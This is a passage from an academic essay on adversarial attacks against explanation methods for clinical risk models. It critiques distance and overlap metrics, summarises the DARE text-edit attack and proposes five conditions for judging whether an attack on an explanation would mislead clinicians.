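The distance in Case B is zero because the usual calculation compares the values of lactate's contributions without regard to their times, and those values are 0.10 and 0.40 both before and after the attack. SciPy's *wasserstein_distance*, a standard software function, takes two samples of values and ignores their times unless the user supplies them separately. PythonOT's *Source code for ot.lp.solver_1d* describes a similar calculation, which compares the quantiles of the two samples.

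Razmi and colleagues chose this distance because they consider it well suited to time series, but their formula leaves unclear whether the calculation uses the hours. Interpreting their distances requires checking their published code to see whether it computes the unordered version, which ignores time completely.

One fix is to use the hours as positions and the contributions as the amounts to move. Lactate would then have 20% of its weight at hour 47 and 80% at hour 48, and Case B would reverse these shares. The distance would be 0.6 hours, which is sensible because 60% of the weight moves by one hour. But SciPy requires the weights to have a positive sum, so this fails for noradrenaline, whose contributions add up to −0.25. Converting contributions to shares also discards their size, so an attack that halved both of lactate's contributions would score zero.

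Another repair treats each contribution as a point with two coordinates, its hour and its size. SciPy's *wasserstein_distance_nd* can compute distances between sets of such points, but the user has to decide what difference in size counts as much as a difference of one hour. In Case B, the distance is 0.30 if that difference in size is 1, and 0.10 if it is 0.1. Neither choice is obviously right, and one that suits heart rate might not suit a yearly cholesterol test.

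*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) instead uses the Wasserstein distance to limit how far an attack may alter the input signal. Its search also uses Euclidean distances to make the changes more effective and harder to notice.

### Ratios, weights and filled-in cells

The ratio of overlap with the target to overlap with the original is undefined if none of the original's main entries remain, so the most complete attack possible has no score. With the Wasserstein distance, the ratio is instead undefined for an explanation that hasn't moved, because its distance from the original is zero. Case B would also have no score, although it has moved.

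The ratio can also make a modest change look like a success. Suppose the original and the target share seven of their ten main entries. The attack keeps those seven and one other original entry, and adds two from the target. The new explanation then shares nine entries with the target and eight with the original, so the ratio is 1.125. Any ratio above 1 counts as closer to the target, even though eight of the ten entries are unchanged. Reporting the two overlaps separately would avoid both problems.

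The time weights are circular when they come from the model's own contributions. If a model relies too heavily on the latest hours, changes in those hours will also get the most weight. Two models would have different weights, so their scores would not be comparable.

Adding up the contributions at each hour, as Razmi and colleagues suggest, can also make them cancel out. In the invented table, the sums are 0.20 and 0.50, which give shares close to the 0.3 and 0.7 used above. If noradrenaline had contributed −0.75 instead of −0.25, the contributions at hour 48 would add up to zero and that hour would get no weight, despite having the largest contributions in the table. Adding up absolute values would fix this. If clinicians instead set the weights in advance, based on how long before the prediction each hour falls, that would fix both this problem and the circularity.

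An attack that changes filled-in cells may fail when someone tries to carry it out in the patient's record. Suppose the developer fills gaps with the patient's own average. The invented patient's 45 empty lactate cells then all hold 2.77, the average of his three results. An attack might change the cell for hour 40 to 1.0. Nobody measured lactate at that hour, so a forger would have to add a new result to the record. That would lower the average to 2.33 and change the other 44 filled-in cells to match. The model would receive a quite different table from the one the attack produced, and the explanation might not change in the intended way.

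A change that looks real can also be meaningless if the cells involved were filled in. If both lactate cells in the invented table were copies of the result from hour 46, Case B would only move credit between two copies of the same number.

### Judging explanations of medical text

Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023), in *DARE*, ask how much an attacker can change an explanation with an edit that still reads naturally in a medical text. They score an explanation method on a text x by

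r(x) = max over x′ of [ distance between E(x′) and E(x) ] / [ distance between x′ and x ],

where x′ ranges over edited versions of the text with the same predicted class. A high r means that a small edit can change the explanation a lot, so lower is better. They link the top of the fraction to faithfulness and the bottom to plausibility. An attack that changes the explanation through an edit nobody would question is, in their view, particularly dangerous.

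The attack replaces words one at a time:

1. It ranks the words by how strongly a change to each would affect the explanation.
2. A language model trained on similar texts proposes replacements that fit the context.
3. The attack discards any replacement that changes the prediction and keeps the one that changes the explanation most.
4. It moves on to the next word until it has changed a set share of the text.

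The choice of language model matters because medical vocabulary is unusual. When the team hid words in hospital discharge summaries, a model trained on such summaries had the right word among its top five guesses 87% of the time, compared with 58% for a small general-purpose model.

They tested four explanation methods on models that predicted satisfaction ratings from 215,063 patient reviews of drugs, the cancer processes discussed in 1,852 cancer research abstracts, and the diagnosis codes for hospital stays from MIMIC-III discharge summaries. None of these is a risk prediction, but the discharge summaries do come from electronic health records.

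The table gives the results for integrated gradients. Similarity between explanations is 1 if they match, about 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they point in opposite directions. Adversarial training adds texts that an attacker has edited to fool the classifier to the training data. Explanation training also teaches the model to keep its explanations stable under attack.

| Text | Training | Similarity of explanations | Similarity of texts | r |
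|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts | Ordinary | 0.06 | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| Cancer abstracts | Explanation | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| Drug reviews | Ordinary | 0.48 | 0.92 | 3.3 |
| Drug reviews | Explanation | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Discharge summaries | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.82 | 2.8 |
| Discharge summaries | Adversarial | 0.00 | 0.80 | 2.5 |

Explanation training worked well on the first two datasets, and it also helped with explanation methods that the team had not used in training. The team reports no result for it on the discharge summaries, which are the texts closest to hospital use. On those summaries, adversarial training improved r slightly, but the attacked explanations remained as unrelated to the originals as before.

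Dividing one distance by the other also obscures how much the explanation changed. For ordinary models, r is worse for the drug reviews than for the cancer abstracts, even though the explanations of the reviews changed less, because the edited reviews stayed closer to the originals. A doctor who wants to know how wrong the explanation could get needs the numerator, the distance between the explanations, on its own.

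DARE tests plausibility more strictly than a limit on the number of changed words would, but it relies on a program to judge it. In a review of an antidepressant, the attack changed "happier" to "anything". The similarity between the original and new explanations was −0.32, while the medical text-similarity model gave the two reviews a score of 0.99. Another edit changed the reported side effect from "sexual dysfunction" to "nerve dysfunction", and the text similarity was still 0.93. To a doctor these are different complaints with different causes, so the two texts don't describe the same patient.

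### Five conditions for a successful attack

The faults above suggest a stricter criterion. The version proposed here counts an explanation attack as successful only if all of the following hold:

1. The altered record is believable.
2. The predicted risk, and not only the class, stays within a stated margin.
3. The explanation changes in clinical meaning.
4. The explanation changes more than it would through ordinary measurement error or retraining.
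5. A clinician who sees the new explanation would act differently.

None of the attack studies described so far applies all five. Each condition excludes something that the others let through.

### A believable record and a steady risk

If an attack works only with an impossible record, the problem is that the hospital's software accepts such records. Rejecting a potassium of 60 is much easier than making an explanation method robust, so a test should assess the two problems separately.

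Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues rank possible changes to a record by a score that combines the change's effect on the prediction, how hard it is to notice, and whether it makes clinical sense. This score is useful for guiding a search but too lenient as a test of success, because a large effect can make up for a change that makes little clinical sense. Making clinical sense should be a pass-or-fail requirement for an attack.

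A fairly direct way to test whether altered records are believable is to mix them with genuine ones and ask clinicians to pick out the altered ones. If the clinicians do no better than chance, the altered records are believable enough. The genuine records are needed for comparison because a suspicious reader will find something wrong with most charts. The attack should also change only entries that somebody recorded, and the software should then recalculate every filled-in value.

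The condition on the risk is needed because a risk can rise from 35% to 49% without changing class. A doctor who then acted differently might be responding to the higher risk, so we could not attribute her decision to the explanation.

Razmi and colleagues tested two stricter versions of their attack, mainly to avoid detection. One penalizes any difference between the model's outputs before and after the attack, which comes close to what is needed. The other requires the original class to lead by a set margin, 0.8 in their experiments. For a model with two classes, that means a predicted risk of death of at most 31% for a patient whom the model expects to survive. The invented patient starts at 35%, so this version would preserve his predicted class but push his risk down, and it would not penalize a fall to 2%.

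A hospital could allow the score to change by, say, two percentage points, as long as it doesn't cross a threshold at which staff act. The margin should be smaller for very low risks, because a rise from 1% to 3% triples the risk.

### A change in clinical meaning

Case C suggests adding up the contributions of variables that measure the same thing. Creatinine and urea would form a kidney group, which contributes 0.35 at hour 48 both before and after the attack. One could then measure the change in an explanation by

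change = Σ_g Σ_t | E(X′)_(g,t) − E(X)_(g,t) |,

where g runs over the groups and t over the hours. This gives 1.10 for Case A, 0.60 for Case B and 0 for Case C. Unlike the earlier measures, it picks out the two misleading changes and ignores the harmless one.

A measurement and the treatment for it should stay in separate groups, even when combining them seems natural, because a doctor draws different conclusions from each. If systolic pressure and noradrenaline were grouped under "circulation", the group's contribution in Case A would be 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 before the attack and −0.25 + 0.30 = 0.05 after it, so the measure would show no change. Clinicians should define the groups before anyone runs the attack, or researchers may be tempted to adjust them until the result looks good.

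Even with sensible groups, the formula can only suggest which changes to look at. It gives a swap between hours 47 and 48 the same score as a swap between hours 6 and 48, even though the second would change the description of the patient much more. Clinicians still have to read the two explanations. Researchers could show each clinician one version and ask what the patient's main problem is, whether it is getting worse, and what evidence supports those answers. If clinicians give the same answers for both versions, the attack has not meaningfully changed the explanation.

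### More than ordinary variation

An explanation may change a lot without any attacker, as it did in the photographs with random noise. If an ordinary error in a blood pressure reading reorders the list as much as an attack does, it makes little sense to count the attack as a success.

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, separate changes in the data from changes in the model. They note that researchers have used "stability" for both, meaning either that similar cases get similar explanations or that an explanation changes little when the model is retrained on new data. A test of an attack needs a baseline for each kind of change.

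For measurement error, a developer can make a few hundred copies of the patient's record and vary each measured value by the known error of its instrument. She computes the explanation for every copy and measures how far it moves from the original. The attack passes if

change under attack > 95th percentile of the changes under ordinary error.

For the retraining baseline, she retrains the model perhaps 20 times, from different random starting points or on different samples of the patients, and compares the explanations of the same record. If another equally accurate model would have given the doctor a completely different list, the original list was partly an accident of training, and an attacker who replaces it has done less damage than it seems.

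Mathematical limits can help in some cases. Baniecki and colleagues study partial dependence plots, which show a model's average prediction for each value of one variable. They prove that when the data change and the model does not, the plot can move by at most

2B × (distance between the old and new distributions of the other variables),

where B is the largest possible prediction and the distance is total variation, which runs from 0 to 1. For a risk model B is 1, so replacing 5% of the patients can move the plot by at most ten percentage points. That is a ceiling on the worst case for a description of the whole model. For one patient's list of reasons, a developer would have to measure what ordinarily happens.

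*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto et al., 2026) offers a precedent from image research by evaluating explanations under both natural and adversarial corruption of the data.

Under this condition, an explanation method that changes wildly with every small error would be almost impossible to attack successfully, because no attack could exceed the baseline. The baseline therefore has to appear next to the result. If ordinary error replaces half of the list every hour, the method has already failed, even if few attacks succeed.

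An attacker can also change an explanation in a way that random errors of the same size rarely do. For example, noise might reorder heart rate and temperature near the bottom of the list, while an attack removes the one lactate result that would have sent the doctor to the bedside. A useful test therefore measures both how often ordinary variation produces that particular change and how far the explanation moves overall.

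### A different decision

The last condition is the hardest to test and the closest to what an attacker wants. Researchers could show clinicians the same patient with the same 35% risk and randomly assign each to see either the original or the attacked explanation. Each would choose what to do next, such as repeating the lactate test, changing the noradrenaline dose, calling a senior colleague or waiting. A third group should see an explanation changed only by ordinary error.

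Many attacks that look successful by top-K overlap probably wouldn't change clinicians' decisions. In several of the experiments with clinicians, adding an explanation to a prediction had little visible effect on what they decided, and altering an explanation that doctors ignore won't change what they do.

If no believable change to the reasons given for a prediction would ever lead a doctor to act differently, attackers are less of a worry, but it is hard to see what the reasons contribute to her decisions.

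Changed decisions vary in how much harm they do, and some do none. An attacked explanation might lead a doctor to order one unnecessary blood test, or to leave a patient in shock untreated until morning. Independent experts should rate how much worse the new decision is, without knowing which explanation led to it.

The condition also needs adjusting when the reader of the explanation isn't treating patients. For example, a vendor might manipulate explanations to hide from an auditor that a model relies on insurance status. Clinicians would not act differently, but the auditor might approve a model she should have rejected. The test should therefore be whether the attack changes the decision that the explanation is meant to inform.

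### When an explanation is right to change

An attack can meet all five conditions even when the new explanation accurately describes what the model did, as in the toy version of RETAIN. If the model now relies on different data, its explanation should change too. The measures above only compare explanations with each other, so checking them against the model requires a separate test.

| | The explanation changes | The explanation stays the same |
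|---|---|---|
| The model now relies on other data | An accurate report of an unstable model | The explanation hides the change |
| The model relies on the same data | The explanation misreports the model | Nothing has gone wrong |

Deletion tests can help show whether an attack changed what the model relies on or only changed the explanation. Suppose an attack moves lactate to the bottom of the explanation's ranking and heart rate to the top. A researcher can remove each in turn from the altered record. If removing heart rate changes the predicted risk a lot and removing lactate hardly changes it, the new ranking is probably faithful. If lactate still has the larger effect, the explanation is probably wrong about the model. Running the same test on the original record shows whether the model's reliance on the two values has shifted. As with any deletion test, it is uncertain what should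 replace a removed value.

If the explanation misrepresents the model, the developer should replace the explanation method. If it accurately describes an unstable model, a better method won't help, and smoothing the explanation would hide the instability from the doctor. The developer has to make the model more stable, or the hospital has to protect the record entries where a small change can alter the prediction.

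Rewarding stability alone is also dangerous. A program that printed "lactate, systolic pressure, noradrenaline" under every prediction would be impossible to attack, and its r in the DARE formula would be zero. Ivankay and colleagues treat robustness as one part of faithfulness, which is reasonable when the model's use of the data has stayed the same. In their results for discharge summaries, attention weights kept a similarity of 0.70 under attack, compared with 0.00 for integrated gradients. Attention was more stable in this test, but that doesn't make it a better account of the prediction.

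### Cost, judgment and missed weaknesses

Asking clinicians to judge attacks takes a lot of their time. To reliably detect a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of doctors who repeat a test, a study would need roughly 90 independent decisions with each explanation. But computers can check most of the conditions first, so that clinicians need to see only a sample of the attacks that remain. Rules can reject impossible records, rerunning the model can confirm that the risk has stayed within its margin, and repeated runs can provide the baseline for measurement error. Hardt and colleagues' three raters judged hundreds of results, so a research team could manage such a review.

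Clinical judgment is also subjective, and two doctors may disagree about whether an explanation's meaning has changed. Researchers can measure and report that disagreement. Using a formula still requires judgment, because someone has to choose K, the time weights and the target. A doctor's stated reason for thinking that Case A matters is easier to dispute than an unexplained weight of 0.7.

The most serious objection is that a strict criterion could hide weaknesses. Suppose an attack completely changes an explanation but needs a slightly implausible record. The attack fails under the five conditions, so a developer might announce that her model is safe, and someone may later find a plausible record that has the same effect. Ivankay and colleagues warn that their own score similarly offers no guarantee against a stronger attack.

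So developers should keep the looser tests but describe the results differently. A large change in top-K overlap shows that an explanation is sensitive and deserves a closer look. Only an attack that meets all five conditions shows that someone could use this sensitivity to mislead a clinician. A study could report how many attacks meet each condition, such as 80 of 100 that kept the risk steady, 45 of those that had believable records, and 12 of those that changed clinicians' decisions. The 33 attacks that had believable records but changed no decision would still give the developer something to fix, and readers could see how much the conclusion depended on the final condition.
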